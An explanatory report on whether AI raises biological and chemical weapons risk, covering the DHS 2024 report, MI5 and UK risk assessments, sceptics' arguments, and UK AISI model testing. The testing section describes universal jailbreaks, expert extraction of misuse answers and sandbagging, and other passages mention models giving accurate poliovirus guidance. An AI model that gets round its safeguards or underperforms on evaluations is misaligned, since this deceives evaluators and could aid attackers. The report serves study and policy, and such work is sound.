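The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI policy gave DHS 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, with "a particular focus on biological weapons". DHS also had to consider how AI could help counter such threats.

The order required DHS to work with the Energy Secretary and the White House science office, and to consult experts from the Energy Department, AI companies, universities and independent organisations that test models. DHS then had to report to the president on which types of AI model might present CBRN risks, and recommend ways to regulate or oversee how developers train, release and publish models. This covered the capability half of a threat assessment, but the order did not ask DHS to identify who might want to use a CBRN weapon.

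The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet for government technology staff, the office finished the 24-page document in late April 2024 and released it on 21 June. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) quotes the central finding that wider use of AI "may lead to significant changes in the landscape of threats" over time. The office thought AI could affect the means of attack, how many people can access them, and how likely an attack is to succeed.

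The office expected publicly available tools to make it easier to find information about producing and delivering biological and chemical weapons. It expected access to a laboratory to remain an obstacle, but worried that "cloud labs", which run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, might reduce that obstacle, particularly if customers could hide who they were.

The findings on regulation were less speculative. The office wrote that American rules on biological and chemical security, and their enforcement, already had known limitations. It warned that these limitations, combined with AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, "both intentional and unintentional". The warning therefore covers well-meaning scientists who accidentally make something hazardous, as well as terrorists.

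FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* also reports that the United States had no overall legal framework for overseeing AI research and development, and that many agencies shared the work, which made it harder for them to exchange information. It adds that AI companies took different approaches to safety and did not all have access to experts on biological and chemical threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told FedScoop that the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

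The office made a long list of recommendations. The main ones were to:

- agree criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to disease or toxicity, out of the public databases on which developers train AI;
- ask for extra credentials from people who use the riskiest scientific databases;
- develop detailed practices for releasing a model's source code and weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves;
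- create a standard way for outside experts to test models before release, and for people to report hazards afterwards;
- write government tests for LLMs that define which answers are unacceptably dangerous;
- protect people who report vulnerabilities, and train model testers in specific threats once they have passed background checks;
- check the identity of customers for high-risk tools and services, and oversee access to remotely controlled laboratories;
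- add AI to the government's existing plans for biodefence.

FedScoop could not tell what the tests for dangerous answers would involve. They may be the hardest item on the list, because water engineers and doctors need many of the same facts about toxic chemicals that an attacker could use, and a public list of forbidden questions would give an attacker useful information.

Several of the other proposals would be worth considering even if AI mattered very little. A company that checks who its customers are can catch someone just as easily whether they learned biology from a textbook or a chatbot. The report is weaker as evidence of how much AI changes the risk, because its published findings depend heavily on words such as "may" and "could", and the press accounts give no estimate of how much more likely an attack had become.

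### What became of the recommendations

The recommendations had no legal force. A DHS spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would explore how to carry them out through existing government groups. The office also planned to include AI in its threat and risk assessments, and in its planning and purchasing for state and local authorities.

The office had little time before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Its legal authorisation had come up for renewal in 2023, but Senator Rand Paul had held the renewal up, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. That commentary said Trump's cost-cutting team was about to close the office, which had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. The *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026*, a House bill introduced in February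 2026, proposed to extend the office's authorisation.

Congress then passed a DHS spending bill that led to the break-up of the office. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026) says he learned of the changes from an online post by the office's training manager, who said her group had moved to FEMA, the federal emergency agency. He thinks some of the transfers make sense, because FEMA already runs much of the department's training and the border agency is well suited to take the equipment that scans vehicles and cargo for radiation. But he expects the work to have much less influence within DHS now that no assistant secretary leads it.

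His account is that of a single specialist, and official records are not entirely consistent on the point. A July 2026 budget document from the White House budget office (OMB, 2026) still lists the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office by name, though this may only mean that the funding has kept its old label.

The people who were supposed to turn the 2024 recommendations into policy have lost most of their standing. Testing of AI models has fared better, though it is unclear whether the DHS report contributed much to that. The Biden administration had separately told the Commerce Department to develop benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, with biosecurity as one of two priorities. CAISI, which is part of that department, now tests models.

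### MI5 on misuse and loss of control

British officials have been more willing to talk about AI in public speeches. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, gives an annual account of the threats his service faces. *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025) described near-record numbers of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from hostile states. MI5 was going through its biggest changes since the attacks of 11 September 2001, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

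He did, however, say that MI5 was looking at the possibility of AI systems getting out of control. iNFOnews.ca's *MI5 chief says China is a daily threat to UK security* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". His wording allows for a system that does damage without malice, which is close to what AI researchers mean by misalignment.

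In October 2026, McCallum also discussed deliberate misuse of AI. He said he gave most weight to bioweapons among the possible misuses, although he described that threat as "not yet realised". He discussed alignment separately. MI5 also has a new AI Threat Assessment Centre.

McCallum's two concerns are recognisably those of effective altruists, so security agencies do take loss of control seriously enough to study it. But studying a possibility is different from putting a 1% or 3% chance on a catastrophe that threatens human survival. When an intelligence officer uses the phrase "not yet realised" in public, it means that attackers have not done this so far, and it leaves open how close anyone has come.

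### Britain's risk register

The British government comes closer than MI5 to publishing numbers. Its *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is the public version of a wider assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. An impact score of 5 is "catastrophic", which means the largest numbers of casualties and the highest economic costs.

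A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a 5–25% chance within five years, or roughly 1–6% a year. The scores are based on a scenario in which up to half the population falls ill.

The government also counts attacks with CBRN weapons among its most significant risks. BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), from a professional body for people who plan for disruption, reports that the previous edition gave a large-scale CBRN incident the same catastrophic impact score as a pandemic but a lower likelihood. The scores are a little hard to compare because the attack score covers two years and the pandemic score covers five.

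An earlier edition of the UK government's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* covers a toxic chemical released indoors or outdoors, contaminated food or water, and a biological agent used against a small target or over a wide area. Only the wide-area biological attack and a nuclear event could have catastrophic effects. The government thought terrorists in Britain were more likely to use knives, vehicles or homemade bombs.

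Britain has never had a large-scale deliberate CBRN attack, but the same document cites two smaller ones. Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian agent, died in London in 2006 after being poisoned with radioactive polonium. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury used the nerve agent Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from it. Each attack targeted one man with a poison that an amateur could not easily have made, so the two cases are little evidence of whether AI would help a novice.

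The register covers events with a beginning and an end, such as floods and attacks. The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and analyses it separately. Officials responsible for each entry in the register must show how chronic risks could make that event worse. The UK government's guide to the 2026 register uses cyber attacks as its example for AI, which can make them faster and easier to launch.

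The register also seems to have no place for human extinction. Officials plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which by definition leaves out "highly unlikely extremes". If they included extinction anyway and accepted Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over a century, the risk would be about 0.07% over two years, which falls in the lowest likelihood band, for risks below 0.2%. The maximum impact score is 5, so extinction would get the same likelihood and impact scores as a very rare attack that killed thousands of people in one city.

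That is reasonable for a document read by local emergency planners and businesses. A hospital can prepare for half its staff being ill, but it can do little to prepare for everyone dying. The absence of extinction from such a list is therefore not an official finding that the risk is negligible.

In the foreword to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, ministers wrote that biological risks pose "an existential threat to our way of life" and gave COVID-19 as their example. The phrase refers to severe disruption of British society, which is quite different from what effective altruists mean by an existential risk. The published findings of the 2024 DHS report are similar in scale. They include warnings of risks to public health, economic security and national security, and press accounts of the report do not mention extinction.

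### What secrecy does to the evidence

Agencies keep most of what they know about these weapons secret, for good reason. Revealing that they knew about a plot might help the plotters identify an informant, and explaining why a past attempt failed could help the next group avoid the mistake. ODNI tells Congress that it can provide more in a classified setting. The British government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of its register.

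Executive Order 14110, which called for the DHS report, also told the Defense Department to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The Academies had to assess how AI, especially AI trained on biological data, could increase biosecurity risks and how it could reduce them, and whether the government's own pathogen data might be dangerous as training material. Their 2025 report concluded that the AI tools of the time could help design fairly simple things, such as toxins, but could not design an entirely new virus.

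A study like that can review what tools do with harmless molecules. It cannot include the most direct test, in which volunteers try to make a weapon, because of the legal obstacles that Bengio and colleagues describe. Even if such a test failed to produce a weapon, the researchers would have to describe the volunteers' mistakes to be convincing, and that could help someone else succeed.

Secrecy also makes it difficult to debate the agencies' conclusions. When an official says that AI-assisted bioweapons are a serious concern, the public cannot tell whether the official has seen evidence of a plot or is relying on published papers. A reassuring official report does not prove that there is nothing to worry about, either.

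Officials often know more than they can say, so people inclined to worry may give them the benefit of the doubt. But secret evidence can also be poor, and fewer people can spot its flaws. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

More openness within government would help a little. FedScoop reported that the DHS office recommended common rules across agencies for classifying information about AI and CBRN threats. The recommendation suggests that in 2024 even officials with security clearances had no consistent way to share this information. Researchers outside government have even less information, and mostly have to judge the threat from past attacks and experiments on harmless substitutes.

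## Why sceptics think skill, materials and motive still hold attackers back

Thorstad's criticism was mostly about extinction. Many biologists and weapons scholars doubt that AI makes even a smaller biological attack much more likely. They point out that such attacks have been rare. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that there have been a few dozen fairly small attacks worldwide since 1970 and that most experts still think a major catastrophe is unlikely. Sceptics think that attackers have lacked skill, materials and motive, and that a chatbot supplies little of any of them.

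### What past attackers managed

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that Ord used as his main example, had money, its own premises and members with scientific training. It worked on biological weapons in the early 1990s but grew a form of anthrax too weak to make people ill, and as far as investigators know, its biological attacks killed nobody. Its sarin attacks were deadlier. One in the city of Matsumoto killed eight people in 1994, and one on the Tokyo subway a year later killed 14 and severely injured 50, by Transformer's count. The cult released the sarin more crudely than it had planned, and according to Transformer, the original plan could have killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

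Aum, a rich and determined group, failed with biological weapons and did less harm than it intended with chemical ones. This reassures sceptics more than it reassures people who worry about AI, because a knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of Aum's mistakes. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory side, which most tests of AI models cover.

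The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the agent, a laboratory and years of practice, and still killed fewer people than many gunmen have. But he may not have wanted to kill many people, so the letters are poor evidence of how much harm a specialist could do.

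The Soviet biological weapons programme had thousands of scientists but still struggled to transfer production of a weapon from one site to another. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how staff at Stepnogorsk, a plant in Kazakhstan, tried to produce an anthrax weapon designed at a Russian institute. They had samples and long written instructions, but could not make the weapon until some of its designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant took another three years of experiments. The whole effort took five years, and the final weapon differed from the original. She adds that contamination sometimes caused failures in both the Soviet and the American programmes.

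Those programmes were meant to produce weapons that an army could store and rely on. Terrorists might settle for much less, particularly with a contagious disease, but they also have to hide. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that the prospect of an inspection or a police raid seems to have made the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum programmes stop work, move equipment and sometimes destroy their own stocks.

Nearly all of this happened before anyone could ask a chatbot for help, so it may be a poor guide to what happens next. The few years since chatbots came into wide use add little evidence. Suppose an attack as deadly as the anthrax letters normally happens once in 50 years, and AI has tripled the rate. The chance of four years without one would still be about 79%, compared with 92% if AI had made no difference. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* accepts that there is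 no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, but argues that this "should not end the inquiry".

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have been predicting since the 1980s that new technology would let amateurs make biological weapons. They said it about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and each time it didn't happen. That record is a fair reason to be suspicious of the same prediction about AI. But none of those tools could answer a beginner's questions, so AI could be the exception if what amateurs lacked was something a chatbot can explain.

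### The tacit-knowledge argument

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, thinks written instructions leave out much of what their writers know, and someone has to adapt them to local equipment, supplies and skills. Some of a scientist's personal knowledge is unconscious and passes to a colleague through long work side by side, often without either of them noticing. Sandbrink thought AI might help with communal tacit knowledge, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says a team creates this knowledge by working together and tends to lose it when the members split up. She criticises analysts who expect AI to remove the tacit-knowledge barrier for counting only the tips that an expert could have written down.

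Olvera adds in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn the physical side of laboratory work from mentors. Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, has long argued that intelligence analysts pay too much attention to materials and machines and too little to the people and institutions using them. She and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley worked together on *The Anthrax Diaries*, an anthropological study recommended in the Hear This Idea podcast *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

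According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, AI-generated protocols can contain serious errors that someone without training cannot identify. Experts can, but they still have to test the advice in the lab. In its introduction to an interview with her, George Mason University (2024) adds that new tools require new expertise, and that knowing a microbe's civilian uses does not easily translate into knowing how to make it into a weapon.

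She also objects to studies that look only at the first stage, because each later stage needs different skills and can ruin the work already done. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made the same point about chatbots, and found no good model of how better access to information would raise the risk across all the stages. It concluded that the AI models then available did not meaningfully add to what an attacker could find online. AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

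AI's effect on an attack depends heavily on how many stages it helps with. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five stages and a group has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, so its overall chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI makes one stage certain to succeed, the overall chance only doubles, to about 6%. If AI instead raises the chance at every stage to 80%, the overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, more than ten times the original. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that help with one stage achieves little, but an AI that gives moderate, sustained help with every stage could matter a lot, and Amodei worries about that kind of AI.

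### Brent and McKelvey's reply

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey make the most direct attack on the tacit-knowledge argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND. They think that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities, such as obtaining what a project needs or carrying out a procedure, and argue that an AI model can put useful guidance on each into words.

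Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a large bomb in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that explains the paper, says he had no real scientific training and learned mostly from the internet. He worked alone from the first idea to the attack, and his notes show him solving one practical problem after another. They claim that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses.

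Brent and McKelvey questioned three AI models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about producing live poliovirus, and judged the guidance accurate. In an earlier version of their paper, from June 2025, they said it might already be too late to put better safety tests in place.

Breivik shows that a motivated amateur can teach himself difficult technical work, but he is one man, chosen as an example because he succeeded. People who tried and gave up did not leave manifestos describing their attempts. Making explosives also did not require him to keep a living culture growing or free of contamination, and amateurs had built deadly bombs before him. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that homemade bombs had already killed hundreds of people when Congress worried about them in the 1990s, whereas AI-assisted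 biological weapons were still hypothetical.

The poliovirus test has a different weakness: it is good evidence that models can describe the work, but it cannot show that a beginner could do it. The models gave accurate guidance, but only in writing, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main argument is that the staff at Stepnogorsk had plenty of written guidance. Controlled trials with real beginners are a better test of whether they could do the work.

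The most plausible position is probably somewhere between the two. A University of Cambridge overview of the debate suggests that AI may not transform the risk but could still lower the tacit-knowledge barrier, especially as laboratories become more automated and standardised.

### Materials and the limits of biology

An attacker who knew exactly what to do would still need a laboratory, equipment and an organism to grow. The Belfer Center at Harvard writes that developing, containing and using biological weapons has so far taken significant resources and expertise. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina and her colleague Claire Dillavou, says that AI speeds up reading, prediction and design, but that people will have to do the physical work for the foreseeable future.

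Materials have become easier to get, however. In 2017, scientists built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to humans, from about $100,000 of synthetic DNA, according to Transformer. They were experts with a proper laboratory, so they had already solved the problems Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. But many groups could afford the DNA, which makes skill and checks on DNA orders more important.

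Jetelina thinks the trade-off between lethality and spread is very hard, though not impossible, to overcome. Ebola can kill up to 90% of those infected but spreads only through close contact, while measles is the most contagious virus known and kills relatively few. Smallpox fits this argument poorly, since it spread widely for centuries and killed roughly three in ten of those who caught it.

The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt has asked colleagues to stop asserting that nothing biological could bring down civilisation. He concedes that most designs fail, but worries about the number of "shots on goal". Noah Smith, who quotes him on the blog Noahpinion, gives a hypothetical example in which AI raises the chance that a given design works from 0.000001% to 0.1%. Over a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from about 1 in 100,000 to about 63%. A sceptic can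 object that each attempt takes physical work, and that the attempts are hardly independent if the same unskilled person makes them all.

### The motive argument

David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people do not want to commit it. Even among violent people, few would choose to cause a pandemic, because terrorists usually fight on behalf of somebody and a contagious disease would not spare the people they claim to defend. Breivik picked a political youth camp as a target. He killed eight people with his bomb and 69 with guns, many of them at the camp.

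The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine a year, and hardly any of these people have attacked anyone. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at CSET, takes this as a sign that having the skill does not make people want to use it. But this is hard to reconcile with the argument about tacit knowledge. If ordinary training in biology does not teach people to make weapons, most of those graduates could not have carried out an attack anyway, so the lack of attacks is weaker evidence about their motives.

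How much a lack of motive protects against attacks also depends on how many people could carry one out. Suppose that one person in a million would release a pandemic if they could. If 50,000 people have the ability, the expected number of attackers is 0.05. If AI raises that to 50 million people, the expected number is 50. Amodei's reply that the motive has to appear only once therefore works only if AI removes most of the skill barrier. Someone who accepts Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account can agree that a few people would try and still expect them to fail.

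There is now some evidence that people do try. Portside describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September 2026, in which users sought help from its model Claude with work that could contribute to biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts. One case may have involved a state or military research group, unlike the disturbed loner Amodei describes. Smith thinks plenty of people would ask an AI for a deadly pathogen, and he may be right, but asking takes far less commitment than months of dangerous work in secret.

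### The warnings of 2026

AI executives became much more outspoken during 2026. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a killer pathogen as their biggest private fear. It acknowledged that engineering a new pathogen takes rare expertise, special equipment and years of failed experiments, but claimed that AI speeds up all of this. Many biologists would dispute that it speeds up every step, because cells grow no faster when a model suggests a better experiment.

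By September, one AI researcher was putting the chance of human extinction by 2030 above 10%. Jetelina wondered whether such claims were accurate, hype before a share sale or a distraction from AI's other problems, and guessed the truth was somewhere in the middle. According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist, told the New York Times that today's chatbots have had a relatively limited net effect on biological risk. He thought models designed specifically for biology might change that.

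Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about threats from technology, that headlines gave the impression that AI had put sophisticated biological weapons within any malicious person's reach. In 2026, the magazine's editor Matt Field examined the executives' warnings. He found that plenty of hurdles remained, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, but one expert told him that without intervention the next year would probably bring "a much more risky circumstance".

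Sceptics and worried experts disagree less than the headlines suggest. Field's expert and Endy both accept that the risk could grow, and few of the worried experts claim that an amateur can make a pandemic today. Bengio and colleagues report that developers added stronger safeguards to some recent models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That uncertainty is a sensible reason for caution, but it is weaker than evidence that the models do provide such help.

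### The argument from priorities

Some critics accept that the danger is real but think people are worrying about the wrong version of it. An article in the Breakthrough Journal, whose writers have long disputed predictions of environmental doom, argues that the AI safety debate dwells on far-fetched routes to extinction and neglects plausible catastrophes. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, though such a war would still kill hundreds of millions of people, or perhaps billions. This is a good objection to using extinction as the test of what matters, but it gives no reason to ignore AI-assisted biological weapons, which the article lists among the more familiar dangers.

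Sceptics worry that focusing on extreme scenarios diverts biosecurity money and attention from natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and state programmes. Pandemics already rank near the top of Britain's risk register, and they can happen without AI. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that several biosecurity projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were costly and ineffective because they rested on exaggerated fears. She would rather strengthen export controls, which force secret programmes to combine equipment from different suppliers, which may not work together. She would also add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, since even an inspection that finds nothing can disrupt a programme.

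Much of what effective altruists fund would also help against those ordinary dangers. Respirators, clean indoor air and early detection work against a natural virus or one that escapes from a laboratory. The complaint is stronger when applied to chatbot safeguards, which don't protect people from influenza.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also wants any rules for AI to wait for evidence from scientists who use it in their work, so that regulators know what it can and cannot do. Such evidence would improve the debate, but defences can take years to build. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), a *Bulletin* article written after scientists used AI to produce new viruses, argues for building layers of defence before anyone has shown that AI-enabled weapons work. Smith could not persuade the futurist Ramez Naam that AI would put doomsday viruses within reach, but they began to agree much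 more when they discussed defences such as monitoring laboratories, cleaning indoor air and speeding up vaccines.

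## How governments test AI models for biological and chemical risk

Sceptics and worried biologists disagree partly about what AI models can do, and the British and American governments have each set up an organisation to measure some of that. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing models in November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on work with more than 30 models. CAISI, the American equivalent, has far less money and largely stopped publishing in June 2026, when Trump administration officials told it to.

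Officials cannot measure how much an AI model would help someone build a real weapon, so testers look at smaller parts of the work and then have to judge how well the results apply to the whole task.

### From a threat scenario to a score

Testers first decide which attacker they are worried about. Steph Guerra, who built up the US government's capacity to test models for national security problems, told RAND (2026) that her team divides the risks into three groups: AI might make it easier for someone to acquire a biological weapon, help them get around checks on materials, or help them design a weapon that does not exist in nature.

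Testers assessing the risk from a biology student who works alone with a commercial chatbot will want to know whether the model can explain unfamiliar methods, write usable instructions and spot mistakes. For a well-funded state laboratory, basic explanations hardly matter, so they will focus on design software instead. A reassuring result for the student is therefore almost no evidence about the risk from the laboratory.

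The choice of tests also depends on the size of the event people fear. Guerra's latest report for RAND deals with events at least ten times as large as COVID-19, which would mean at least 70 million deaths, based on the confirmed toll. Someone concerned with events of that size will mostly test knowledge of contagious viruses. A counter-terrorism officer worried about a single city would also want tests on toxins and industrial chemicals.

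Specialists then list the skills the scenario requires and write questions or proxy tasks for each. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. Secrecy also helps prevent developers from training a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would raise the model's score without making it more useful to an attacker.

The main kinds of test answer different questions:

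| Kind of test | What testers do | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Ask hundreds of technical questions and grade the answers automatically | The model knows the subject | Whether a user would ask the right questions or could act on the answers |
| Long-form task | Ask for full written instructions for an experiment | The model can plan an experiment on paper | Whether a beginner could carry it out |
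| Agent task | Give the model a goal, software and access to databases | The model can do digital work by itself | Anything that needs hands or equipment |
| Safeguard test | Have experts try to obtain forbidden answers | For an attack that works, how much effort it took | Whether the answers are correct, or any use to a novice |
| Uplift study | Compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet | The model changes what people achieve | How they would do with a dangerous agent, in secret, over months |

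Testers usually want results both with a model's safeguards and without them. A model that refuses a third of the questions scores poorly even if it could have answered them all. AISI therefore switches off some safety filters to find out what a model can do, as it explains in its *Incident Report* (2026). Testers have to leave the filters on to find out what an ordinary customer could get from the model.

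Test results for a model without safeguards matter even if the developer never releases that version, because users may be able to bypass the safeguards. AISI has found a "universal jailbreak" for every system it had tested by December 2025. This is a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. The answers AISI obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

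AISI also gives the same questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, so that it can compare their scores with the model's. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, officials will want to know whether a specialist would have scored 30% or 90%.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. When AISI improved the software and instructions around one leading model, its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. In 2026, AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability. Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has seen models do this when told to, but by December 2025 it had no evidence that they do it spontaneously.

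Testers report to the developer, preferably before release, so that it can fix weaknesses. AISI also compares results with developers' own capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which companies have promised extra safeguards. MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre draws on AISI's expertise, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Intelligence analysts still have to judge intent, because testing a model cannot reveal it.

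This testing depends on the companies' goodwill. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and a developer that dislikes its findings can release the model anyway. The relationship was close from the start. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI could hardly test unreleased models without the companies' cooperation, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

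### AISI's biology and chemistry results

AISI's longest-running test measures knowledge. It uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, covering subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts got 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In 2022, AI models scored about 40% below the experts' score in biology, or roughly 23%. They overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% above them, or roughly 61%. Chemistry scores were catching up quickly.

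A lead of 23 percentage points is too big to be luck, since chance alone might move a score of 61% on 280 questions by about six points either way. The comparison with experts is less solid. AISI accepted some people without doctorates if they had equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy, which may not prepare someone for questions about laboratory technique. Most biologists also specialise, and would do worse on a wide-ranging test than on one in their own field. But a model's breadth of knowledge might be useful to an attacker, if Sandbrink is right that AI can supply knowledge that normally takes a team.

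AISI also tests whether models can work out what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. A model first beat the experts at this in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that AISI tested did so. The experts scored 44%, and the best model scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%. In another test, models answered a beginner's questions about photographs of, for example, equipment readings or colonies in a dish. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on its three versions, and models first overtook them in mid-2025.

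AISI scores protocols, the written instructions for an experiment, on a ten-point scale. A score below five means that the protocol lacks something essential and the experiment would fail. AI models do the grading, which could introduce errors, but AISI checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024.

AISI then asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with a leading AI model as with the internet alone, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, so the share of people who succeeded with AI depends on the share who succeeded without it. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. If half the internet group had succeeded, about 82% of the AI group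 would have.

This is good evidence of uplift in writing, but the evidence on laboratory work is mixed. AISI says novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, while Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that an outside trial found no significant benefit.

Models also did worse on longer digital tasks. AISI tested whether AI agents could design plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA that biologists routinely use in genetic engineering. The agents had become good at some of the preparation but still struggled to complete a design from start to finish. Even so, AISI thinks their help could cut the time a person needs to design a plasmid from weeks to days.

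AI agents do worse on whole tasks than on the individual steps because every step has to succeed, which is also why a whole attack is harder than any one of its stages. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will finish the task only about 35% of the time, but at 99% per step it will finish about 90% of the time. Small improvements on each step can therefore make progress on the whole task look sudden. The plasmid result supports the sceptics about 2025, but they would be unwise to rely on it for long.

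AISI's safeguard tests also gave mixed results. Its experts extracted answers about biological misuse from two models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes with a publicly known trick, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. But in February 2026, it announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may stop being a good measure of protection. Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

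These figures come from models released by October 2025. AISI has published many test results since then, but most are about hacking. Its two main biological studies of 2026 both appeared on 26 October and deal more with specialised biological models than with chatbots. In one, AISI found that removing dangerous data before training an open-weight protein model is an effective safeguard, but further training may be able to undo it. In the other, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild a published biological AI tool from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original offers less protection.

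### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026, the British government announced another organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab. It will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from two AI companies. According to the government's text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing power and credits for its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide access to its biological AI models.

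The lab's first job is to use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. AISI will continue to test models and will get another £120 million, according to Reid (2026) in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* adds that another £65 million will pay for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, but that many details of the lab's remit are still to come. Hindustan Times describes a second purpose, to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, though the work the government has announced so far is mostly defence against disease.

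The companies' £200 million is worth less than the same amount in cash. Model credits let the lab use a company's product without paying, and they probably cost the company a good deal less than the listed price. The lab cannot use them to pay a virologist or rent a building. Credits could still be very useful to researchers who need to run large models for months.

The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government hopes philanthropists will add to its funds. Its independence from the AI industry is more doubtful. If its researchers come to depend on two companies' models, they may be reluctant to criticise those companies, and Britain has few other experts to call on. The industry already has links to the government. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to advise the prime minister on AI.

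### American testing from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

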